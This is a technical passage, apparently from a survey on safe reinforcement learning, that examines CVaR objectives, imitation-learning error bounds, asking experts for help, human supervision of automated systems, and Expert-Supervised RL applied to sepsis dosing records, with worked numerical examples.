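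A method can combine aversion to chance with optimism about estimation error. McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC algorithm limits the CVaR of cost, but during exploration it assumes that uncertain actions have higher reward and lower cost than estimated. This is a good way to learn in a simulator, but on real patients it would mean trying the doses about which least is known.

### Why CVaR resists step-by-step optimisation

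Most reinforcement learning works backwards from the end of an episode. A program finds the best last action for each state, then the best action before that, and so on. This works because the average cost of an episode equals the average, over the possible next states, of the average cost from there on. CVaR over a whole episode has no such rule, because whether an episode is among the worst 5% depends on everything that happens in it.

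The problem follows from the formula for CVaR, which requires the policy to minimise the expected excess of the cost over the best threshold t. Suppose the cost is minutes of dangerously low blood pressure and t is 10. Late in a stay, a cautious dose adds 2 minutes for certain, while a fast dose has a 10% chance of adding 9 minutes and otherwise adds none. The patients in the table have the same blood pressure now and differ only in what happened earlier.

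| Minutes so far | Expected excess, cautious dose | Expected excess, fast dose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 8 | 0 | 0.7 | cautious |
| 12 | 4 | 2.9 | fast |

A policy that sees only the present blood pressure cannot make all these choices. The patient with 12 minutes is also above the threshold, where every extra minute counts the same, so the policy stops being risk-averse and minimises the average. A clinician who recalculated CVaR at that moment, over the worst 5% of what could still happen, would compare 2 minutes with 9 and give the cautious dose. This conflict, in which a plan that was best at the start no longer looks best later by the same measure, is called time inconsistency.

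Adding the cost so far to the state supplies the missing information. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced this idea for CVaR in 2011, and later work extended it to other risk measures. The extra variable is also called a "stock" or a "budget". *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) subtracts each reward from a running budget. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, prove that a policy can then be optimal without using anything else from the past or randomising. The program fixes t, solves an ordinary task on the enlarged state, and repeats this for other values of t to find the best.

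In the original version, the program learns the excess only at the end of the episode, which makes learning slow. More seriously, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the usual update rule settles on a useless estimate of zero for every state unless the program restricts its estimates to a special class of functions. Their version penalizes each step for the excess it causes, so a step that takes a patient from 8 to 17 minutes receives a penalty of 7 immediately. They prove that repeated updates then converge to the correct values, and they bound the error from dividing the running total into intervals. Chávez and Li use the same method for a wider class of measures.

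Enlarging the state removes the computational obstacle but not the time inconsistency, so the patient with 12 minutes still gets the fast dose. A hospital may reject that behaviour, and should ask to see what the policy does once a patient has passed the threshold. The hospital also has to give the policy the running total during deployment. If the software restarts mid-stay and resets the total to zero, the policy will treat the patient as if nothing had gone wrong.

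Two alternatives avoid the problem by changing the objective. One is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step. This restores the backward calculation but overstates the risk. For example, if each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of a cost of 10, nested CVaR at 5% is 100, the total if all ten costs occur. The CVaR of the total cost is about 22.5. Petrik adds that nested CVaR can give different scores to two policies whose returns have the same distribution.

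The entropic measure works step by step without this exaggeration. Its drawback, Petrik notes, is that β depends on the scale of the costs, so a developer who switched from pounds to pence would have to divide β by 100 to keep the same policy.

Lin and colleagues use the exponential form to optimise something close to a failure rate. They define a safe set of states and consider the probability of staying in it for n steps, which shrinks roughly like Λ<sup>n</sup> for large n. Maximising Λ is a problem of the entropic type, where the cost of a step is the logarithm of the chance of staying safe. A dosing policy that acts once a minute for 50 hours would need a Λ of about 0.99999997 to meet the illustrative requirement. Their method seeks the highest possible Λ but doesn't guarantee that it is high enough. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the system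 can move between all the safe states under every policy, so they don't cover a neural network acting on continuous measurements.

### An error in published methods

For several years, many researchers preferred to add the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state instead of the running cost. The program adjusts this level after each step, so it might optimize for the worst 5% of outcomes after one event and the worst 20% after another. A risk level is easier to divide into intervals because it lies in a fixed range, while the running cost can take any value. Several papers offered proofs that the method finds the best policy if the intervals are fine enough.

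Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this is false no matter how fine the intervals are. Their counterexample has a single decision. Each episode starts in one of two equally likely states. The first gives a reward of 10. The second offers a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The objective is the average reward over the worst half of episodes.

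With the certain 0, the worst half of episodes all pay 0, so the value is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10, so the value is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the risk-level method returns 4.

CVaR equals the average under the worst allowed reweighting of the outcomes, as if an opponent made bad outcomes more likely. In the true problem, the policy is fixed first and the opponent responds to it. The method wrongly reverses this order when it optimises each state separately, which lets the policy respond to the opponent, an advantage it will not have in use.

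Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value the method assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR of reward, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In a variant of the same example, they showed that no single policy of this type is best at every initial risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Muni and colleagues' algorithm covers all levels in one run because it solves the task for every starting value of the running total.

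These results do not affect the running-cost methods, as Hau and colleagues stress. The risk-level calculation is also correct for a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. But the flawed version had spread to applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles. An assessor who finds a risk level in a policy's state should disregard the training program's reported CVaR and re-estimate it from complete episodes.

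### How much data the tail needs

Every bound above applies to the true CVaR, which a developer can only estimate. In 10,000 episodes, the worst 1% consists of 100 episodes and the worst 0.01% is a single episode. A policy that fails at twice the permitted rate has a 14% chance of completing all 10,000 episodes without a failure, in which case its estimated CVaR would not reflect the problem.

CVaR is hardest to estimate when failures are rare and severe. Policies A and B both have a CVaR of 20, but 10,000 episodes contain about 100 of A's failures and only about 10 of B's, so the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 2 for A and more than 6 for B.

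Theoretical results are similar. Chávez and Li bound the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy for finite MDPs, assuming a simulator that can start from any state and action. For CVaR, their general formula grows with 1/a<sup>2</sup>. For a problem with 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and an error tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 500 million samples for the average cost and 5 trillion for the worst 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These are upper bounds, and a good algorithm may need far fewer. But neither figure applies to neural networks, and the worst 1% is a hundred times larger than the fraction in the illustrative requirement.

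### What recent algorithms guarantee

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with a family of risk measures of the form

$$\min_t \{\, t + E[g(X-t)] \,\}$$

which includes CVaR. They apply the measure to the cost of single steps, pooled over all episodes, instead of to the total cost of an episode. This makes the problem easier to solve with standard software, but it breaks the link to a failure rate. Imagine 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 unsafe steps in all. They could all fall in one episode, or in 1,000 different ones. Leaving discounting aside, the step-level CVaR is the same, while the share of episodes with an unsafe step is 0.01% in one case and 10% in the other.

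The theorems allow for neural networks. If some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare for every t near the best one, the Lagrangian method loses almost nothing compared with the original problem. Another theorem shows that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to t and the multipliers no longer help. It assumes that the inner learning program always returns a policy close enough to the best one, but the program used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), does not guarantee this. The theorems therefore describe an idealised training process and do not limit the cost of the trained network.

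In four simulated navigation tasks with random noise added to the actions, the trained policies had a cost of exactly zero, while policies trained by PPO without constraints had average costs between 38 and 207. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method "can strictly prevent any constraint violations". But each figure is a mean over the last 10 episodes, and 10 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 26% of episodes. The method also reduced the reward, from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button-pressing task.

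Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, add CVaR to tree search, which chooses each action by simulating many possible futures and storing the results in a branching tree. Their main theorem says that if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true one exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once the program has visited each internal node of the tree N times. For one cost and a worst fraction a,

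$$N \ge \frac{4 \ln(2/\delta)}{a^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

With 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, this is about 148,000 visits per node for the worst 10% and 14.8 million for the worst 1%. The formula does not include episode length, although total cost can grow with every step, so the real requirement may be larger. The guarantee covers an idealised search in a correct simulator. A second version allows for simulator error by adding a margin that shrinks as visits accumulate, but the margin's size depends on a constant that the researchers did not use in their experiments.

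Those experiments covered four simulated traffic scenes, with 30 runs each. On the highway, the second version had a CVaR over the worst 10% of 0.24, compared with 0.70 for ordinary tree search. It is unclear whether it met the safety limit of 4 over 20 steps, or 0.2 per step, because the scores could be totals or averages per step. All seven methods scored between 0.24 and 0.79, so they all met the limit if the scores are totals but all exceeded it if the scores are averages per step.

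McCarthy and colleagues offer no theorem about the trained network, and state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. Their experiments do show how risk aversion can itself cause a failure. In the maze with the guard, an earlier algorithm that limits CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes found the safe long path in 6 of 10 training runs. In the other 4, it took neither path because it had overestimated the cost of the long one and stopped exploring. ORAC found the long path in all 10 runs. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, the earlier algorithm found the long path in 3 runs and ORAC found it in 8.

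In harder navigation tasks, each unsafe step had a cost of 1 and the limit on CVaR was 10 per episode. Here c is larger than C, so the limit does not bound how often an episode contains an unsafe step. A CVaR of 10 over the worst quarter of episodes would mean that at most about 6% of episodes contain 40 or more unsafe steps. ORAC exceeded the limit in the button task, where its CVaR over the worst quarter was 12.7, averaged over ten trained networks.

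The most realistic test was a simulated building that must stay at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts. The limit on CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes was 720. ORAC averaged 703, while the ordinary constrained algorithm exceeded 720 even in its mean cost. But ORAC's results varied by about 26 between training runs, so some of the ten networks probably exceeded the limit. An operator deploys only one network, and the average does not show whether that network meets the limit.

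## Using demonstrations, advice and interventions from experts

A risk-averse objective sets how heavily bad outcomes count, but the agent still has to learn which actions lead to them. Experts can supply much of that knowledge. They can also write safety rules that software enforces, or provide a default action that the policy follows unless a statistical test supports deviating from it.

Most of the resulting guarantees limit how much worse the policy can be than the expert, so the expert's own failures count toward the total allowed. If clinicians cause a serious failure in one stay in 20,000, a policy that imitates them can add at most one more per 20,000 stays and still meet the illustrative requirement.

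### How small errors compound

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning. A developer records the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. The training data covers only states the expert reached, so one wrong action may lead the network to a state outside that data, where further mistakes are more likely.

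Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action in 0.1% of the expert's states (ε = 0.001), an episode has T = 100 steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy sees the same states as the expert, so the chance of at least one mistake in an episode is at most Tε = 0.1. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, for up to 100 steps. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

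$$T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon = 10$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states this bound and notes that the quadratic growth does occur in some tasks.

In their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the developer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it act. The expert then records the right action for each state the policy reached. The developer adds these labels to the data, retrains on everything and repeats. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to and show how to recover from them.

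The new bound depends on u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states it reaches itself, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1, meaning that the expert can recover at little extra cost, this is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The theorem for DAgger itself adds a term that does not grow with episode length and shrinks with more rounds of training. If nobody can undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. An ε of 0.001 is also harder to achieve here, because the policy has to agree with the expert in more varied states.

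The same argument bounds the probability of failure if an episode counts as 1 when it contains a serious failure and 0 otherwise. Cloning adds at most Tε = 0.1 to the expert's failure probability, a thousand times the illustrative requirement. A policy with the same error rate in the states it reaches itself adds at most uTε, where u is now the largest increase in the chance of serious failure that one wrong action can cause. If u is 0.001, this bound is 0.0001, which equals the requirement and leaves no room for the expert's own failures.

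Whether u is small depends on the equipment as well as the expert. A tenfold overdose could kill a patient whatever the clinician does next, so u may be close to 1 if the pump accepts any dose. A hard limit on how far the dose can change in one step would make a small u more believable.

DAgger also puts partly trained policies in control while it collects data. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to choose some actions in early rounds. They tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. A hospital would have to use simulated patients, and the policy would learn to recover only from mistakes the simulator reproduces.

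### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

A per-step error of 0.001 leaves open how the errors are spread. If they fall one at a time in every tenth episode, the extra cost can reach 10. If they all fall in one episode in 1,000, where the policy is wrong from start to finish, the extra cost is at most 0.1. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore bound the share of episodes that contain any wrong action. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the policy gives less probability to the expert's actual action. With probability 1 − δ, the trained policy's expected return then falls short of the expert's by at most

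$$\frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible return, n the number of demonstrated episodes and |Π| the number of policies the program can choose from. The length of the episode does not appear, although R usually grows with it when every step earns a reward. In that case the shortfall grows linearly.

The bound requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and a policy in Π that matches this expert exactly. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as most networks do, because otherwise ln |Π| grows with episode length.

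For a yes-or-no failure, R is 1. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formula gives 140/n, so it takes 1.4 million demonstrated stays to bring the extra failure probability down to 0.0001. A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has far more possible settings, which raises the number to about 18 billion stays. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, but with so few, the bound no longer supports the safety claim.

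Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with episode length in experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, but did in a bracket-matching task, where longer episodes required a more complicated policy.

Clinicians fit the conditions poorly. Two doctors may treat the same patient differently, and when experts vary like this, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, though this matters less if the experts' outcomes hardly vary. A doctor may also react to something the records omit, such as how pale the patient looks, so no policy available to the learner matches the doctor's decisions. The error can then depend on episode length again, and more data will not remove that dependence.

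Foster and colleagues also proved that, in general, questioning the expert during training cannot beat cloning with the same number of episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure the expert's effort by the number of states labelled rather than the number of episodes. Their algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run and asks for the expert's action there. They too assume that the expert is consistent and that one of the available policies matches the expert. For a million policies, 100 steps, 95% confidence and an extra failure probability of 0.0001, their theorem requires about 20 million labels if u is 1, but only about 20,000 if u is 0.001. In tests on four simulated robots, the algorithm matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels.

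### Doses and steering angles

A policy can exactly match an expert's choice between braking and accelerating, but it will nearly always be slightly off when it imitates a dose or a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. An error that grows 10% per step, for example, becomes about 14,000 times as large over 100 steps.

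The proof uses two systems that a program cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has an expert who keeps it stable but whose corrections would destabilise the other system. A program that imitates the demonstrations must therefore amplify errors in at least one system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and even acting at random eventually outperformed every learned policy.

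This is a worst-case result. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in their experiments with a walking figure, which also had continuous actions. The theorem mainly concerns smooth policies that react only to the present state, with no randomness beyond simple added noise. Cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover states near the expert's usual path. In the simulation, policies did better when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. However, committing to several doses in advance is risky in intensive care, because the policy ignores new measurements until the sequence ends.

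### Safe under every plausible reward

Demonstrations also contain information about what the expert is trying to achieve, which is useful where there is nothing to copy, such as on a new road layout. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, describe each state by a list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights w. They also assume that the expert's expected return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, which rules out many weights. From the set W of weights that remain, the program takes the worst case and chooses the policy that does best in it:

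$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in W} \; w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Here μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. Suppose the expert takes a route worth 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With a tolerance of 25, both rewards remain possible, so the program selects the second route. In one experiment, the expert's map had four kinds of terrain, and the learned policy had to cross a larger map with a fifth. The policy avoided the fifth kind completely because the demonstrations didn't rule out a heavy penalty for it.

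This caution covers only hazards that the features can express, so if the features do not distinguish ice from wet road, the policy cannot avoid ice. If the expert is worse than the tolerance allows, the program can discard the true reward. The guarantee applies only to expected reward.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) applies similar reasoning to unknown limits on expected cost. If several demonstrated policies satisfy the limits, so does any policy whose expected features are a weighted average of theirs. Suppose the only feature is minutes of low blood pressure per stay, and two clinicians who practise safely have averages of 2 and 6. A policy that averages 5 is also safe, but one that averages 7 may not be. The guarantee depends on every demonstration being safe, and it again concerns averages.

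### Asking for help

A policy can also consult an expert during deployment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each step a probability of avoiding irreparable harm and multiply these probabilities across all steps. They assume that an action the expert considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, they prove that in the worst case a program must either query the expert constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the expert alone would cause none.

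If the expert's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the algorithm's total extra risk and its rate of queries both approach zero as the number of steps grows. This is much stronger than an ordinary regret bound, which only requires the average loss to approach zero. To derive a numerical bound such as 0.0001, however, an assessor would need to know how fast the risk changes between similar patients.

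*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar rule. The program acts alone if the state is close to earlier relevant queries, and otherwise asks for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If its underestimates for two possible actions are 60% and 30%, it asks 10% of the time. This bounds the probability, under the imitator, of events that are unlikely under the demonstrator, even if the environment never resets.

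An agent that uses neural networks needs a way to decide when to ask an expert for advice. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested one at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Their network makes several predictions of the range of possible returns, each learned from a different part of the data. During training, the car asks for advice if these predictions disagree about CVaR, which suggests a lack of experience, or if the worst predicted returns for its chosen action vary widely, which suggests that the situation itself is risky. The expert is a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the surrounding traffic. In the best version, the expert drives for five steps, and then the car must drive without advice for five. A budget limits advice to a share of the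 training steps.

The table gives the failure rates of the finished policies, which drove without the expert. A policy failed when it collided with something, left the road or ran out of time.

| Training method | Failures, 75% traffic density | Failures, full density |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 33% | 44% |
| One step of advice at a time, 50% budget | 33% | 47% |
| Five steps at a time, 50% budget | 26% | 39% |
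| Five steps at a time, 75% budget | 36% | 53% |
| Five steps, 50% budget, and the car stops when uncertain in use | 24% | 33% |

The policy did worse with the largest advice budget than with no advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to excessive reliance on the expert. Each setting had only three training runs, and results typically varied by several percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The trigger also compares uncertainty only with recent values, so a car that was uncertain everywhere would request advice only at its most uncertain moments and otherwise continue without it. Advice made training more effective in these experiments, but even the lowest failure rate is about 2,400 times the illustrative requirement.

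### Relying on a human supervisor

A policy does not request help when it has high confidence in a wrong action, so operators often have a person watch it and step in. If the policy errs in one episode in 1,000 and the person catches 90% of the errors, one episode in 10,000 still fails, which meets the illustrative requirement. This calculation holds only if the person catches 90% of the errors this policy actually makes, including the ones hardest to notice.

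A hypothetical policy makes 1,000 errors in a million episodes. Of these, 800 are obvious and the human misses 8, while 200 are subtle and the human misses 92. The human therefore misses 100 errors in total and catches 90%. The developer then retrains the policy and removes all the obvious errors. The policy now errs in only one episode in 5,000, but the human still misses 92 errors per million episodes, and the catch rate has dropped to 54%. An assessor who applied the old catch rate to the new policy would expect the human to miss only 20.

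Measuring the catch rate also takes many supervised episodes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, an operator needs at least 29 errors, all of them caught. At one error per 1,000 episodes, that takes about 29,000 supervised episodes, nearly as many as a direct test of the whole system. Planting errors in a simulator is quicker, but it measures only how people respond to the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant.

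Crash investigations show how supervision fails in partly automated cars. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The drivers had nevertheless met the car's criteria for attention, which Tesla addressed in a December 2023 recall.

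These figures show that a hazard can be in plain view for several seconds without the supervisor acting. They do not give a catch rate, because they leave out every occasion on which a driver reacted in time. Taking over can also cause a crash. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of that. The simple calculation with a 90% catch rate leaves out crashes of this kind.

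NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigation agency, examines two crashes in which Fords using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered, although in both cases a driver just ahead had swerved around the same obstacle. NTSB found that one driver had relied too much on the automation and that the other, who was impaired and speeding, probably had too. The conditions were probably also beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle, so the automation, its backup and the driver all failed in the same situation. The driver monitoring system was also weak, because a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer.

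Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own observations. It may take a different form in hospitals than in driving, because a nurse often has minutes to correct a dose but watches several patients, and a wrong dose can look like a reasonable clinical choice. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its staff catch errors at the same rate as drivers. It could measure its own rate by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations for simulated patients, then recording how many wrong ones they follow and how long they take to correct the rest. The wrong recommendations should come from the policy's recorded errors, and the hospital should count subtle errors separately.

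The dosing example already relies on nurses, because the safety team assumed that only one serious failure in ten would end in lasting harm. If the hospital also counted on the same nurses to reduce the failure rate from one in 1,000 stays to one in 10,000, it would be relying on their vigilance twice, and a distracted nurse could miss both chances to intervene.

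## Departing from expert practice only where the data support it

A hospital that cannot count on nurses to catch a policy's errors can limit where the policy may differ from its clinicians. Its records contain more patient outcomes for usual doses than for unusual ones. Several methods keep the usual action unless there is good evidence for another.

Expert-Supervised RL (ESRL) combines expert input with an adjustable level of risk aversion, and it has been applied to intensive care records.

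### How Expert-Supervised RL chooses an action

*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) takes the clinicians' most common action in each state as the expert's choice. Its Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models of the task. Each model is a complete MDP with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Updating the prior with the records produces the posterior, which gives more weight to models that fit the data.

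The program draws a number of models from the posterior, say 250, and splits them into two halves. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each state and time step, it does the following:

1. In each of the first 125 models, it finds the action with the highest expected return, assuming that the policy already worked out for the later steps will take over afterwards. The action that wins in the most models becomes the candidate.
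2. In each of the other 125 models, it compares the candidate with the clinicians' usual action. The share of models in which the candidate is no better is an estimate of the probability that departing brings no gain.
3. If this share is below a level α that the user has chosen, the policy takes the candidate. Otherwise it takes the usual action.

Suppose the candidate is a higher dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and it does no better than the usual dose in 5 of the 125 models. That share is 0.04, so the policy departs from practice at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01, which allows at most one such model. An estimate of 0.04 from 125 models has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so a new draw of models could reverse the decision at α = 0.05. Drawing more models reduces this error but takes more computing time and adds no information about patients.

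The policy is meant to depart from standard practice only when an action has both a clear advantage and enough records to support it. If clinicians rarely try a dose, its estimated value should vary widely from model to model, and the policy will usually keep to standard practice. If clinicians disagree, the records cover more doses and the policy departs more easily.

### What the regret theorem covers

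For T recorded episodes of τ steps, with S states and A actions, the main theorem is

$$E[\text{Regret}(T)] = O\left(\tau S \sqrt{A\,T \log(SAT)}\right)$$

Its five parts as a guarantee are:

- The property is the expected return lost against an ideal version of the same method, which knows the true model when it picks its candidates. It concerns neither failures nor how the policy compares with clinicians.
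- The bound is the formula above, multiplied by a constant that the paper does not give.
- There is no confidence level. The theorem limits an average over all the models and datasets that the prior allows, so one particular hospital could do much worse.
- The assumptions are that the true model is itself a draw from the prior, that states and actions are finite, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the number of sampled models grows with T, and that no tested probability equals α exactly.
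- The conditions of use are those that produced the records, including the same kinds of patients.

Ignoring the constant, the formula permits an average loss of about 2,200 per episode in the sepsis study described below, where no episode can earn more than 10. The permitted loss falls below 10 only after about 765 million episodes, and the study had 12,991. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer of the draft of *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) objected that the bound "trivially holds" because the definition of regret lacked a sum over episodes. The final paper includes the sum, but the bound still holds trivially for a dataset as small as the sepsis study's.

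Sonabend-W and colleagues also state that the bound does not depend on the quality of the behaviour policy, which cannot be true in general. Suppose that treatment is a single decision and doctors always give drug A, which has a reward of 0, and never B or C. The prior allows B and C each a reward anywhere between 0 and 1. Every sampled model therefore favours leaving A, so the learned policy departs from the doctors' practice, but no number of their records can show whether B or C is better. A policy that always chose the better drug would earn 2/3 on average, while the learned policy earns 1/2. This difference of 1/6 per patient never shrinks as records accumulate, although the theorem implies that it must. The proof uses a counting argument from online learning, where the program gathers data on the actions it favours by trying them.

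The example also shows that, in practice, a drug nobody has ever given can pass the test if the prior is optimistic about it.

### Riverswim and sepsis

Riverswim is a standard toy problem in which a swimmer moves left or right between six positions for 20 steps. Swimming left always works and earns 0.005 at the far left. Swimming right often fails, but at the far right it earns 1 with probability 0.6. A program that explores too little learns to collect only the small reward. Sonabend-W and colleagues trained an expert policy online, added varying amounts of random behaviour, and recorded as few as 200 episodes for the offline methods to learn from. They ran each learned policy for 10,000 episodes and repeated the procedure 50 times.

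ESRL did well whether the recorded expert was nearly consistent or quite erratic. Behaviour cloning also did well at every noise level, so the test added little to plain imitation on this task. Methods that estimated the value of each action without such a test mostly failed for lack of data. The test did help in one early decision, where the average over the sampled models favoured swimming left. The models' estimates differed so much that the policy kept the expert's choice of swimming right, which was correct.

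The medical experiment used 12,991 episodes of sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Each episode had ten steps of four hours. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 1,000 clusters based on 46 measurements and used the clusters as states. The 25 actions combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The reward was a rescaled score of organ function.

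The learned policy differed little from the clinicians' practice. Sonabend-W and colleagues concluded that the data did not contain enough information to improve on that practice, and that methods which ignored uncertainty could do substantially worse. Both conclusions rest on models fitted to the records, since none of these policies was used to treat patients.

The amount of data explains this caution. The researchers trained on 80% of the episodes, or about 104,000 observed steps. The 1,000 states and 25 actions form 25,000 state-action pairs, so each pair has about four observations on average. Clinicians also favour some doses heavily, so many pairs must have fewer than four observations or none. In one common state, with plentiful records, the policy departed from practice at every level of α tested, from 0.01 to 0.1. In a rare state, all the doses examined had nearly the same estimated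 value, and the researchers suggest that a doctor could choose the one with the fewest side effects.

### What the significance level leaves open

The level α limits the estimated probability that a departure brings no gain. It does not limit the harm if the departure is a mistake. Suppose a candidate dose adds 0.1 to the expected return in 120 of the 125 models and lowers it by 3 in the other five. The dose passes at α = 0.05, although on average it lowers the return:

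$$0.96 \times 0.1 - 0.04 \times 3 = -0.024$$

The test can also miss rare injuries, because each model compares expected returns. A dose that slightly improves the average organ score but causes a stroke in one patient in 1,000 could have the higher expected return in all 125 models. Sonabend-W and colleagues recognise that treatments carry secondary risks, but warn that including them in the method might require strong modelling assumptions. They propose comparing the learned policy with one that always takes the safest action, and preferring the safe policy if the two are equally valuable. This is sensible if clinicians can identify the safest action.

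The number of tests also matters. With 1,000 states and ten steps, the program runs 10,000 tests. If the posterior is correct, fewer than 5% of the departures at α = 0.05 should be mistakes, meaning no better than usual practice, but that still allows up to 50 mistakes in 1,000 departures. If a patient's treatment departs from practice at all ten steps, and each departure has a 4% chance of being a mistake, the patient has up to a 40% chance of at least one mistake. Splitting the sampled models into halves does not protect against a misleading dataset, because both halves come from the same records. If a few patients happened to recover well on an unusual dose, that dose will look good in both halves.

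All these probabilities depend on the prior. One NeurIPS reviewer considered it a strong assumption that the prior matches the true distribution of models. The published paper's response is that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, so any reasonable working model will do. This is true with thousands of observations per pair but not with four. A common default prior is equivalent to one imaginary observation of each possible next state. With 1,000 states, four real observations make up only 0.4% of the total. If the imaginary observations added up to one instead of 1,000, the real ones would make up 80%.

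The default prior is not cautious, because it assumes in every sampled model that a dose nobody has tried leads to a nearly even mix of all 1,000 states. An average state would be a great improvement for the sickest patients, so the untried dose could beat the usual one in almost every model and pass the test because it has no records. The sepsis policy stayed close to practice, so this evidently did not happen on a large scale there. An assessor should still ask for the prior and for a list of departures that rest on fewer than, say, 50 observations.

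Clustering can also make a drug appear harmful, because patients in the same cluster still differ and doctors tend to give more of the drug to those who look worse. Using 100 clusters would raise the average to about 42 observations per pair but would group together patients who differ more. Causes missing from the records can also make a drug appear harmful, and more episodes do not remove this bias. Sonabend-W and colleagues urge users to question the quality of the data, but their method does not check for hidden causes.

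ESRL does not provide a probability of serious failure, but a hospital could make a rough estimate of its own. If the policy departs from practice in 1% of stays, and these departures are to add no more than 10<sup>-4</sup> to the overall probability, then at most one in 100 of those stays may have an additional serious failure. An increase of 10<sup>-4</sup> would by itself use up the whole illustrative requirement.

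### Approving a whole policy at once

High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, tests the complete policy instead of one state at a time. A program uses the records to estimate the reward the new policy would have obtained, giving more weight to cases where the clinicians acted as the new policy would. It then computes a lower confidence limit on this estimate. The new policy replaces the old one only if the limit is high enough.

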